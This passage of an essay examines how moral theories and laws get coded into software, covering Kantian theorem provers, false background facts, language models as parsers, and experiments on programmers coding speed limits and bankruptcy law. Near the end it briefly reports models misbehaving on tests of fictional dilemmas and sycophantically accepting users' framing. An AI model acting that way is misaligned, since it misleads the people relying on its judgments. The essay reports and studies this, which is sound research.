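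A formal rule-following system also needs somebody to turn measurements into statements. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that there are many ways to do this. If one designer makes "Ada's pulse is dangerously fast" true from 130 beats a minute, 129 counts as safe, but another designer might have chosen 120.

A program can be faithful to its theory even when its facts are wrong. A utilitarian nurse who trusted the same loose sensor would also fail to call the ambulance, but she would still be a utilitarian.

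### What happens without B3

Background facts can do more damage, because a single one may affect every case the program considers. Olson used three to derive the contradiction in Karli's false promise to Jan: somebody else wants travel money (B1), a promise to repay gets someone the money only if the other person believes it (B2), and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones (B3).

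If a programmer leaves out B3, the proof fails because nothing connects false promises with disbelief. No other proof of a contradiction is possible, because the remaining statements can all be true together. They are true in a world where everybody makes a false promise to somebody, everybody believes the promises, every false promise gets its maker the travel money, and Karli wills exactly what is true. This world is consistent with B1, B2 and all of Olson's rules, so the false promise is permissible. Olson does not discuss this case, but the result follows from the published rules.

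If people really were that gullible, false promises would still work even if everyone made them. The verdict would then be faithful to the practical reading of Kant, and anyone who disliked it would have to object to that reading. But if the programmer simply forgot B3, the program gives the same verdict about our world, where the theory forbids the promise, because it treats a description that omits trust in the same way as one in which people are gullible.

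Missing facts therefore make this program more permissive. With no background facts, it would permit all three acts that Olson uses it to condemn: making the false promise, murdering a rival for a job and never helping anyone. Olson includes a default that makes a maxim impermissible unless the system can prove it permissible, but this default has no effect here because the main rule already treats the absence of a contradiction as enough for permissibility.

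### What happens when the program learns of one liar

Now put B3 back and add one more fact: somewhere in the world, a man called Tom has made his cousin a false promise to repay a loan. Karli has never met either of them. She plans to borrow her travel money from Jan and really will pay it back, so her maxim is to promise Jan repayment in order to have travel money. The following derivation is not Olson's either, but it uses only Olson's rules:

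1. Tom has made a false promise, so by B3 nobody believes promises to repay.
2. B2 covers honest promises as well as false ones. So no promise to repay causes anyone to have travel money, and Karli's promise to Jan does not cause her to have it.
3. By rule R3, anyone who wills something also wills whatever it implies. In this logic, everything implies a statement that is already true. So in willing her maxim, Karli also wills that her promise does *not* cause her to have the money.
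4. By rule R6, acting on a maxim implies that the act causes the purpose. So by R3 again, Karli wills that her promise *does* cause her to have the money.
5. By rule R2, nobody wills both a statement and its opposite. This is a contradiction, so Karli's honest promise is impermissible.

The third step uses R3 in the same way as Olson's proof about murder, which first derives that killing rivals would not get Karli a secure job and then infers that she wills this. A critic might object that the step means Karli wills every fact about her world, including Tom's lie, but the same objection would apply to Olson's proof.

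The derivation never uses the universal law, so the result would be the same if Karli were the only person who wanted to borrow money. The new fact is also true, in the sense that every real city has somebody like Tom. The program's verdict got worse with more accurate information because B3 was already wrong, and the facts about honest borrowers had not revealed the mistake.

In practice, promising survives occasional breaches, and the words "few" and "most", which Olson plans to add to the logic, would allow for them. With only "all" and "some", a programmer could partly capture this by writing that trust fails once at least three different people make false promises. But someone would have to choose the number, and one that suited a village would be absurdly low for a country.

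Singh's assumption about trust is safer because it applies only when everyone states the same falsehood, so one liar makes no difference. But it doesn't cover a town where nine in ten people lie.

### True descriptions that mislead

A true input can also lead to the wrong verdict. Olson notes that we could truthfully describe Karli's murder of Jan as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", and that her maxim might then count as permissible.

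This happens because Olson's method of building universal laws replaces anything named only in the act with "some". The law is then that everyone who wants to get a job over a rival destroys some collection of cells, which people do whenever they brush their teeth. Nobody has to murder Karli under this law, so the contradiction disappears. Adding the fact that destroying these particular cells kills Jan would not help, because the law would still require other people only to destroy some cells or other.

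That description is obviously a trick, but others are harder to judge. Singh discusses a man whose maxim is "When I am a man, I will marry a man", with the goal of sharing his life with his husband. Critics of Kant worry that the formula forbids this, since there would be no more children if all men did it. Kantians often reply that the man's maxim is really to marry the person he loves, which everyone could adopt. Seeing this requires knowing that people usually marry for love and not because of their partner's gender alone.

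Singh also formalizes Korsgaard's solution to an old problem about lying. Bill comes to your door looking for Sara, whom he intends to murder, and you tell him that she is out. Critics say that Kant must forbid this lie, because if everybody lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing them. Korsgaard replies that Bill is hiding his plans and assumes that you know nothing about them. Your maxim is therefore to lie to a liar, and the lie would still work if everyone adopted that maxim. The verdict depends on whether Bill is honest about his plans, because Korsgaard accepts that her argument fails if he announces that he is a murderer. In that case, she says, you should refuse to answer.

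More facts would not tell us which description to use, since "murders Jan" and "destroys a collection of cells" can both be true of the same act. Before anyone can apply the formula, somebody has to make the moral judgment that Jan's being a person matters and her being made of cells does not. Olson cites the Kantian philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill here, and concedes that the system may reduce the need for human moral intuition without removing it. Herman thinks people learn which features of a situation matter through their moral upbringing, before they test any maxims. O'Neill looks to the principle on which the agent actually acts. Karli knows that she is killing a rival, so the description about cells does not express her maxim, but a theorem prover has only the maxim that somebody typed in.

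A bad description threatens faithfulness in a way that a faulty sensor does not, because describing the act can be part of applying the theory. Kant's test, for example, applies to the maxim on which someone acts, so applying his theory includes identifying that maxim. A program that is given the maxim carries out only part of the theory.

Utilitarian programs are less vulnerable to this problem, because Jan's death reduces well-being by the same amount whatever we call it. But they still need a list of the outcomes and the people affected. Charisi and colleagues observe that choosing which features of the data a system uses is, to some extent, choosing a moral theory. For example, if the inputs record only consequences, a program can't use them to judge people's motives.

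### Language models as input parsers

Singh imagines a complete "ethics engine" with three parts. An input parser would translate a real situation into a maxim, the Kantian test would evaluate it, and an output parser would turn the result into an instruction. Singh built only the test and called the translation an open problem.

Singh's example is a military drone that might bomb a weapons factory, although shrapnel could hit civilians in the hospital next door. The parser should produce a maxim with the war as its circumstance, bombing a factory beside a hospital as its act and a quick end to the war as its goal. A parser that left out the hospital would have failed. But even if the maxim includes the hospital, the verdict might not reflect it, because Singh's test considers only the maxim's own goal. The hospital could affect the verdict only if a background fact connected bombing near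 hospitals with how long wars last.

Researchers have since used language models for parts of this job. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to translate moral principles and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) used language models to translate legal provisions into a deontic logic that allows exceptions.

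The accuracy of these translations depends on what counts as success. *PolicyKG* (2026) tested whether a small language model could tell what type of norm each of 443 institutional policy rules expressed, such as an obligation or a permission. The model classified 86.9% of the rules correctly and got about 58 wrong. A simple statistical classifier that counted words did slightly better, at 90.3%. Classifying a rule is much easier than writing a maxim, but an error can still turn a permission into an obligation.

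Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, came closer to what Singh had in mind. They had GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model translate short arguments, many of them about medical ethics, into four logics in Isabelle, including the one Singh's version extends. Each of the 103 cases had premises, a conclusion and an explanation linking them. If Isabelle could not prove the conclusion, the language model revised the explanation and tried again, up to three times. The best combination succeeded in 80 of the 103 cases (77.67%).

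But "succeeded" means only that the conclusion was proved. The formulas may not have meant the same as the English. In one case, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life, and the conclusion to be proved is that you ought to treat him. The first proof failed. GPT-4o then proposed adding that the obligation to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. This principle is sensible, but it is a moral premise that GPT-4o supplied to complete the proof. A system that is given the conclusion and allowed to add premises until the proof works could also prove a bad conclusion.

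De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind describe a similar gap in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They used a language model to find moral dilemmas in four classic novels and encode each as a situation and two duties. A logic solver checked whether a person in the situation could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of the 185 dilemmas passed. The researchers acknowledge that the solver checked the encoding, not the story. If the model had wrongly written "she cannot do both" into the situation, the dilemma would have passed even if the character could easily have done both in the novel.

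A parser also has to identify what matters in a messy situation. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of moral reasoning skip this step. Their test cases leave out irrelevant details and use words like "steal" and "save", which signal what is morally important.

Kilov and colleagues asked six language models and members of the public to identify the morally relevant features of various cases, and had other people compare the answers in pairs. On 12 published cases, four models did better than the public and none did worse. On 12 new cases with less moral language and more irrelevant detail, three of the six did worse than the public. The researchers estimate that judges would prefer the human answer to that of the weakest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 59% of the time. The researchers had selected the best human answer for each case, which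 put the models at a disadvantage. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

Newer models seem less easily distracted. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), eight models named very similar features with and without irrelevant details, although the number of features often changed. However, a model that overlooked the same important feature every time would also do well on this measure.

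Language models may also accept whatever description the user gives them. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model to produce better moral arguments. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But on posts asking for everyday advice, it accepted the user's framing in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%, and it still sided with whoever was telling the story about 44% of the time. If Karli told such a parser that she planned to destroy some cells, it might well write a maxim about cells.

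### People reason from bad premises too

A defender of moral programs can reply that people also trust broken instruments, hold false beliefs and describe their own acts in flattering terms. If a person can be a faithful Kantian despite this, perhaps a program can too.

This is right about faithfulness, at least for mistakes about facts, but the same mistake can be more dangerous in a machine, partly because it reaches more people. A nurse with a false belief harms her own patients, while a firm that puts B3 into its software gives it to every robot it sells. As early as 1964, a newspaper reported the expanded version "Garbage In—Garbage Out—At Machine Speed". But the firm can also correct every robot at once, which is not possible with nurses.

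People also notice absurd conclusions. Someone who concluded from B3 that honest borrowing is wrong would immediately suspect B3, but a theorem prover would accept the result. Charisi and colleagues mention the "Cake or Death" problem, in which a machine is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or bake them a cake. The problem is trivial for people because they have common sense, which programmers have to encode explicitly in a system based on logic.

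A language model could now read each verdict and flag the strange ones. It is better to use these flags as a reason to check the inputs than to overrule the verdicts, because some theories have strange implications. A checker that overruled every surprising verdict would gradually replace utilitarianism with common sense.

Ben may believe the robot's verdict without knowing that it relies on a premise like B3. The hacker dictionary entry *GIGO* records a second meaning, "Garbage In, Gospel Out", a joke about people's excessive trust in computerized data. But a formal system's premises can be easier to find than a person's, because Isabelle can list the facts that a proof used. For example, Singh states three assumptions about what people believe and explains the proof that you may lie to Bill as though it relied on them, but the code shows that it used none of them. A reader who checked the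 code would discover that the formal proof is not Korsgaard's argument.

Different mistakes require different checks:

| Mistake | A check that can catch it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An inaccurate estimate | Vary the estimate and see if the verdict changes | Errors larger than anyone thought to try |
| Contradictory premises | Look for a possible world where they are all true | Premises that are consistent but false, such as B3 |
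| A false or missing background fact | Try cases with known answers, including acts the program should permit | Facts that none of the cases depend on |
| A misleading description | Have several people describe the act and compare the verdicts | Features that nobody mentions |

Farjami and colleagues include the second check in their system. This check would have caught the contradiction in Singh's assumptions about jokes, but it would not catch the mistake about honest borrowers, because B1, B2, B3 and Tom's lie are consistent with one another. A test case in which Karli borrows money honestly in a world with one liar would catch that mistake.

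The last check can show that a verdict depends on the description, but somebody still has to choose between the descriptions. *Principles2Plan* (2025) describes a prototype that involves people at a similar point. A language model drafts specific ethical rules for a situation from general principles, and a person can refine them before the system makes a plan. This works only if the person knows enough about the situation to notice what the draft leaves out.

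Computer professionals have long used "garbage in, garbage out" as an excuse. In a 1961 letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, reprinted by Word Histories, W. E. Patton complained that they had coined "Gigo" to defend their position. He argued that a proper system covers input, processing and output, and has controls to make sure the results are right. The same applies to a firm that sells care robots, since it cannot expect Ada to know that her robot needs a fact about trust.

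Some mistakes will get through anyway. Charisi and colleagues propose an "ethical black box", like a flight recorder, that would store a robot's data and the internal states of its ethical reasoning. If the robot failed to call an ambulance for Ada, investigators could use the recording to find out whether the sensor was loose, a background fact was false or the description left out her chest pain.

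## What happens when different people or models apply the same rules

A flight recorder might show how one firm's robot applied its rules, but a second firm could have coded the same rules differently. Singh's and Olson's versions of Kant's formula diverged in this way, although two versions are too few to show how often it happens. If the text of a rule determined the program, programs written separately from it would give the same verdicts. Researchers have tested this with laws, which should be easier to code than moral theories because drafters try to make laws precise and courts have settled many questions about what they mean.

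### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Programs written to enforce the same law can give very different results, even for speed limits, which look like the easiest kind of law to automate. A speed limit involves only two numbers, and speeding is usually an offence whatever the driver knew or intended. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti gave 52 programmers the recorded speeds from an hour-long commute and the speed limits along the route. Working alone, each programmer wrote a program to issue tickets. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

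The data were not to blame. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the speeds came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius. The programmers, computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, had two weeks to finish. They differed partly because a speed limit leaves open what counts as one offence. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second on a road with a limit of 30 mph, and ten readings in a row are 29, 31, 33, 30, 32, 38, 37, 31, 29 and 31. Here are four ways to count the offences:

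| What the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 30 | 7 |
| Every unbroken run of readings above 30 | 3 |
| Every unbroken run of readings above 35 | 1 |
| Every unbroken run of readings above 40 | 0 |

Even if the programmers who wrote the first two programs agreed about how fast the car went and when it was speeding, they would still disagree about whether four seconds of speeding is one offence or four. A police officer with a speed gun never had to answer that question, because the gun doesn't produce a continuous stream of readings.

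Counting runs doesn't remove the problem either, since the number of runs depends on how often the sensor takes a reading. If the sensor took one only every two seconds, it would record 29, 33, 32, 37 and 29, and the second program would issue one ticket instead of three for the same drive.

The last two programs ignore some speeding, as do most police officers, who allow drivers 5 to 10 mph over the limit. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, warn against perfectly enforcing laws whose makers implicitly assumed leniency. In the experiment, hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it, which is a good reason to allow some tolerance. Whether the tolerant programs contain a mistake depends on whether "the law" means the text alone or the text together with the way people enforce it.

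The full range of results overstates how much people disagree about one text, because the programmers did not all have the same instructions. Shay and colleagues told one group to implement the letter of the law, and gave others a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed. They recommend such specifications and rigorous testing to reduce the variation. This would probably work, but whoever writes the specification would then decide what counts as one offence. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports their warning that decisions like this need someone with rule-making authority.

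Afterwards, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. They all said no except one, who would accept it if she could build in a secret exception for herself. This is some evidence against the slogan that coded ethics is the designers' ethics, since these designers had written rules they didn't want to live under. However, they may have disliked automatic tickets in general, rather than the way their programs counted offences.

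### A bankruptcy rule that most teams got wrong

The speed-limit experiment compared finished programs. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) also studied how people write them. The researchers asked 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into an online tool that asks people about their debts and tells them how the law applies. Five teams had one computer scientist, four had two, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student who had some professional legal experience. The researchers recorded the teams' screens and conversations and saved a copy of the code every 30 seconds, so they could often see where a mistake came from.

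Bankruptcy cancels many debts, but the teams' excerpt lists three kinds that usually survive it:

- debts from certain kinds of fraud and theft
- child support and alimony
- money owed for education, unless repaying it would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents.

The courts agree that each debt has to be considered separately. Suppose Tom owes child support and a student loan. He will still owe the child support after he goes bankrupt, but he may be able to get rid of the loan if repaying it would be an undue hardship. A correct tool must give him both results. The three kinds of debt have only 2³ = 8 combinations, so this part of the task was small.

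Only two of the 15 tools got it right, one from the nine teams of computer scientists and one from the six teams with a law student.

Some tools ended the questions as soon as a user reported owing child support, so Tom would never have learned that he might escape his student loan. Several teams thought that people who owed money because of fraud could cancel the debt by taking out a student loan. One pair of computer scientists noticed that this didn't seem right but decided it was what the text meant.

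The law students generally understood the law, and Escher and colleagues did not catch them misstating it in discussion, but the students' written instructions for their partners were incomplete. One student's flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a debt from fraud, without any questions about other debts. Other students never explained what to do about people with several kinds of debt, so the computer scientists had to guess. In one team, the law student pointed out that the tool was skipping a question. The computer scientist answered that any problem must be in the written outline, and they left the tool as it was.

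The experiment is too small to show whether legal expertise helps. One of the six teams with a legal expert succeeded (17%), compared with one of the nine teams of computer scientists (11%). If one more of the nine had succeeded, the computer scientists would have had the higher success rate, at 22%. The experiment does show that adding an expert doesn't guarantee a correct program.

In both successful teams, the partners spent time correcting each other. In one, a computer scientist thought the rules about different debts depended on one another until their partner looked up the law and argued otherwise. In the other, the law student asked what each file of code did and eventually wrote instructions that looked much like code, while the computer scientist asked about the court cases that the law student read aloud.

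### How a vague phrase became a strict one

"Undue hardship" is open-textured, and American courts apply it in two main ways. Most require debtors to prove that they couldn't maintain a minimal standard of living if they repaid the loan, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Courts in two federal circuits consider all the relevant circumstances instead, which is more lenient. A fully accurate tool would therefore have to account for where the user lives.

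None of the nine teams of computer scientists recognized that the phrase "undue hardship" was ambiguous. Six teams asked users whether repaying the loan would cause undue hardship, which preserves the wording of the law but leaves the legal judgment to the person seeking advice. Two teams borrowed a definition from disability law, where the phrase concerns hardship for employers. The remaining team left hardship out, so its tool treats every student loan as impossible to cancel.

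All six law students saw the difficulty. One refused to put an interpretation of "minimal standard of living" in the code, and the tool told users to consult a lawyer. The other five gave the phrase a definite meaning that was stricter than the courts' own. Many of the students used the federal poverty line, which was about $30,000 a year for a household of four. Under that definition, a family of four with an income of $31,000 and heavy medical bills would not qualify, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above the poverty line. Another tool asked whether users would be unable to afford food, water or other basic necessities. Judges have been more generous, allowing debtors small comforts such as a pet.

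These teams worked separately but made the same kind of mistake. They wanted sharp categories because they thought a computer needed them, and the ones they found were harsh. So people who code a rule independently can agree because they share ideas about what is easy to program, even if the rule's text supports a different reading. Escher and colleagues leave open whether coding usually makes vague laws harsher. A programmer looking for a sharp line could also find one that was too generous.

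The participants did not notice their errors. When Escher and colleagues asked whether court clerks could use the tools to decide real cases, 15 of the 19 computer scientists said yes and all six law students said no. The computer scientist in the successful mixed team was among those who said no, so at most two of the 15 had worked on a correct tool, and at least 13 were willing to let a court rely on a program that got the law wrong.

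The teams consisted of students and recent graduates, who took about three hours on average, including a practice task. They did not have to follow professional testing standards. A company that had refined its software for years would probably make fewer mistakes, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying their results to such companies.

But real systems have also contained serious errors. Escher and colleagues describe one from Colorado, documented by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, in which the state's benefits software asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars". The word did not appear in the law or the official guidance, so nobody could defend the question as one reading of a vague rule. In Australia, legal errors in the "robodebt" system led the government to demand hundreds of thousands of welfare repayments that people did not owe. Witt, Huggins and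 colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, put the resulting settlement at more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

### How similar lawyers' code is

Many of the bankruptcy teams' mistakes arose between the person who understood the law and the person who wrote the code. Witt and colleagues gave both jobs to three research assistants with legal training, who translated sections of Australia's Copyright Act into a deontic logic that allows exceptions. In the first week, they each worked alone on the sections that let people copy work for purposes such as research, criticism and parody. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on a list of basic terms, then separately coded other sections.

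To compare two coders, Witt and colleagues divided the number of items the coders shared by their average total. For example, if one coder wrote 60 rules, another wrote 40, and 10 were the same, the similarity would be 10/50, or 20%. They repeated the comparison after tidying the code, for instance by making the names of terms consistent.

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes a follow-up experiment with two groups of four law students in Dhaka. The researchers first trained the students to break each sentence of the Act into parts, such as a subject, a predicate and an object, and to build terms from these in a fixed way. The students then coded some sections while the researchers monitored them, and others without help. The researchers compared the code again after matching by hand the terms and rules that had the same meaning. The table shows the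 average similarity in both experiments.

| Who wrote the code | Terms as written | Terms after tidying or matching | Rules as written | Rules after tidying or matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three coders, working alone | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| Three coders, after agreeing on terms | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |
| Two groups, without monitoring | 47% | 58% | 18% | 38% |
| Two groups, with monitoring | 89% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

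The three coders may have agreed on some things despite the 0%. One coder might write the single rule "if A or B, then C", while another writes "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". These are equivalent, but a program that compares text will treat them as different. In the section on research and study, one coder used a single term where another used eight, and programs that differ in this way can still give the same verdict in every case.

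High similarity can mislead too. Suppose two programs have 97 rules in common out of 100, but only one includes the exception for research. They would disagree about every student who photocopied a chapter under that exception. Faithfulness depends on how often the programs reach the same verdict, and the best way to measure that would be to run them on the same disputes.

The follow-up paper concludes that its method drastically increases agreement, but its figures are more convincing as evidence that supervision does. The two groups reached 97% agreement while the researchers were monitoring them, and may have agreed partly because both picked up the researchers' reading of the Act. Without monitoring, the same trained students reached only 38%, although on different sections, which may have been harder. This is higher than the 17% that Witt and colleagues' coders reached alone, but those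 were different people, and the two studies processed the code differently before comparing it.

Witt and colleagues distinguish agreement among coders from legal accuracy. They point out that restructuring a rule to suit the programming language can accidentally change its meaning. If all the coders follow the same convention, they may all make the same change.

Tax law suits software better than some other kinds of law because so much of it is already arithmetic. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language designed for the French tax code. Programs in M++ follow the law section by section and clause by clause, and the language makes it easier to prove things about them. This should also make it easier for a tax lawyer to check each clause against its code, which the law students in the bankruptcy experiment could not do. But even tax software involves many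 decisions about how to interpret the law. At the conference where Hartzog and Conti presented the speed-limit experiment, the legal scholar Harry Surden said that this was true of TurboTax, a popular American program, and that the tax authorities accept its designers' decisions more or less without question.

### Telling disagreement from error

Suppose two programs apply the same rule to 100 yes-or-no cases and disagree about 20 of them. If every case has one right answer, one program is wrong each time they disagree, so they make at least 20 mistakes between them. They could also both be wrong about any of the other 80, so their agreement doesn't show that they're right.

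This reasoning fails if the text leaves the 20 cases open, because both programs could then be faithful to the rule. Their disagreement would be evidence of underdetermination. We can't tell from a count of disagreements whether a program misapplied the rule or the rule left the case open. Escher and colleagues could call 13 tools wrong because the courts had already settled how the rules about different debts fit together. In the speed-limit example, the words "30 mph" give no reason to prefer three tickets to seven.

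Letting the implementers see each other's reasons can show whether a disagreement comes from a mistake. In one of the bankruptcy teams, a computer scientist thought that a "debtor" was somebody who was owed money. Once the other partner produced a definition, they both used the word correctly. But two programmers who disagree about whether a long stretch of speeding is one offence could explain their reasons fully, understand each other and still disagree. This kind of disagreement will last until someone with authority settles it.

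The test isn't perfect, since people sometimes give in to a confident colleague or cling to a mistake. But it is more informative than the number of tickets or the percentage of shared rules, because it distinguishes misreadings of the text from questions the text doesn't settle.

### When a language model reads the rules

Language models can read a principle in ordinary English, so nobody has to turn it into a flowchart or formal logic. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution, as published in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and relies on the model's judgment, with a short list of things the model must never do. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and since revised several times, gives more weight to an order of authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions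 of developers who build products on its models, and then those of users.

Neither document is a moral theory, but both contain moral principles that a model has to apply to cases nobody listed. Suppose a care robot's written rules include "Keep Ada's secrets unless her health is at serious risk." Ada has missed her heart tablets for two days and doesn't want Ben to know. Two models could interpret the rule correctly and still reach different conclusions about whether the risk is serious, because the rule doesn't settle this case.

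He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that legal systems control ambiguity through means such as appeals, while AI training has no comparable safeguards. They tested two remedies borrowed from law on 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations. One was to rewrite ambiguous rules, and the other was to tell interpreters how to read the rules, much as courts have accepted principles for reading statutes. Both made the judgments of a panel of interpreters more consistent.

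Greater consistency would help anyone who has to rely on these models, but rewriting a rule to achieve it can make the rule less faithful. If somebody changed Ada's rule to "Keep her secrets unless she has missed her tablets for three days", every model would reach the same verdict, but the number three would have come from whoever rewrote the rule, like the poverty line in the bankruptcy tools. A rewrite is faithful only if it keeps to what the people who wrote the original rule meant, and measuring agreement doesn't test that.

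Models can also respond differently when principles conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated scenarios in which a model has to choose between two legitimate values. They compared the answers of twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and found more than 70,000 scenarios where the models' behaviour diverged significantly. This number doesn't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult. The models also came from companies with different policies, so many of the differences probably have nothing to do with how a model interprets a particular text.

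The study is more useful for finding faults in a document. Zhang and colleagues found that strong disagreement between models was a good sign of a problem in the written specifications, such as two principles that contradict each other or one that can be read in several ways. A company could use such disagreement to find these problems before releasing a model, much as differences among Shay and colleagues' 52 programs showed that nobody had defined what counts as a single speeding offence.

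A firm could make all its robots agree by giving them the same model. But this would be like copying one of the 52 ticketing programs into every police car. Every driver would face the same rule, whether or not the programmer had read the law correctly.

Unlike an ordinary program, which applies a rule in every case its code covers, a model that has learned a principle in training may apply it in some situations and not in others, even if it can explain the principle perfectly well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) investigated how far such training carries over to other situations. When they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training a model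 directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score, but the model did no better on separate audits.

This is encouraging for people who want models to follow principles, because the training that worked in new situations included advice, explanations and stories, whereas practice on similar cases taught the models something narrower. It is also another reason not to rely on tests of a few famous dilemmas. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So a model trained on a written principle might not always act on it, even if everyone agreed about what the principle required.

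### From laws to moral theories

The error rate in the bankruptcy experiment is probably a poor guide to how often careful people would make mistakes when coding a moral theory. The teams had an afternoon, and none of their members had trained in both law and programming. Singh and Olson knew both the philosophy and the logic and had far more time. Yet Singh's printed axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim, and in Olson's example a single false promise destroys all trust. Time and expertise should reduce errors, but these two cases suggest that some will remain.

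Gaps like the one in the speed limit will not go away with more time, and they affect some moral theories more than others. The unmanned aircraft that Dennis and colleagues programmed compares plans partly by counting their violations at each rank. Suppose one plan takes it below the minimum safe height for ten seconds, another takes it briefly across two closed areas, and all these violations have the same rank. The aircraft will fly low if the programmer counts the low flight as one violation, but it will cross the closed areas if the programmer counts every second separately. A classical utilitarian program doesn't have this problem, because total well-being is the same however we divide a flight into acts.

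The pressure to replace a vague word with a sharp line also exists in ethics. When Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set their threshold for the doctrine of double effect at 0.5, there was no court ruling to show whether this was too strict or too lenient. Several teams of programmers might well choose the same convenient number, as several law students chose the poverty line, but their agreement would not make the number part of the doctrine.

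The lack of rulings also makes errors harder to find. A legal researcher can compare a program's answers with court decisions, but someone checking a moral program would have to rely on verdicts that nearly all followers of the theory accept. For instance, if a program meant to implement Kant's formula permits Karli's false promise, its programmers have almost certainly made a mistake.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on a moral theory by giving 20 teams the same statement of the theory, the same background facts and the same 100 cases, including some whose verdicts the theory's followers agree on. The teams would first code the theory separately, then read each other's programs, discuss their reasons and correct anything they recognized as a mistake. If most disagreements disappeared, the main problem would be careless coding. If the teams understood one another and still gave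 different verdicts, they would probably have found questions that the theory leaves open.
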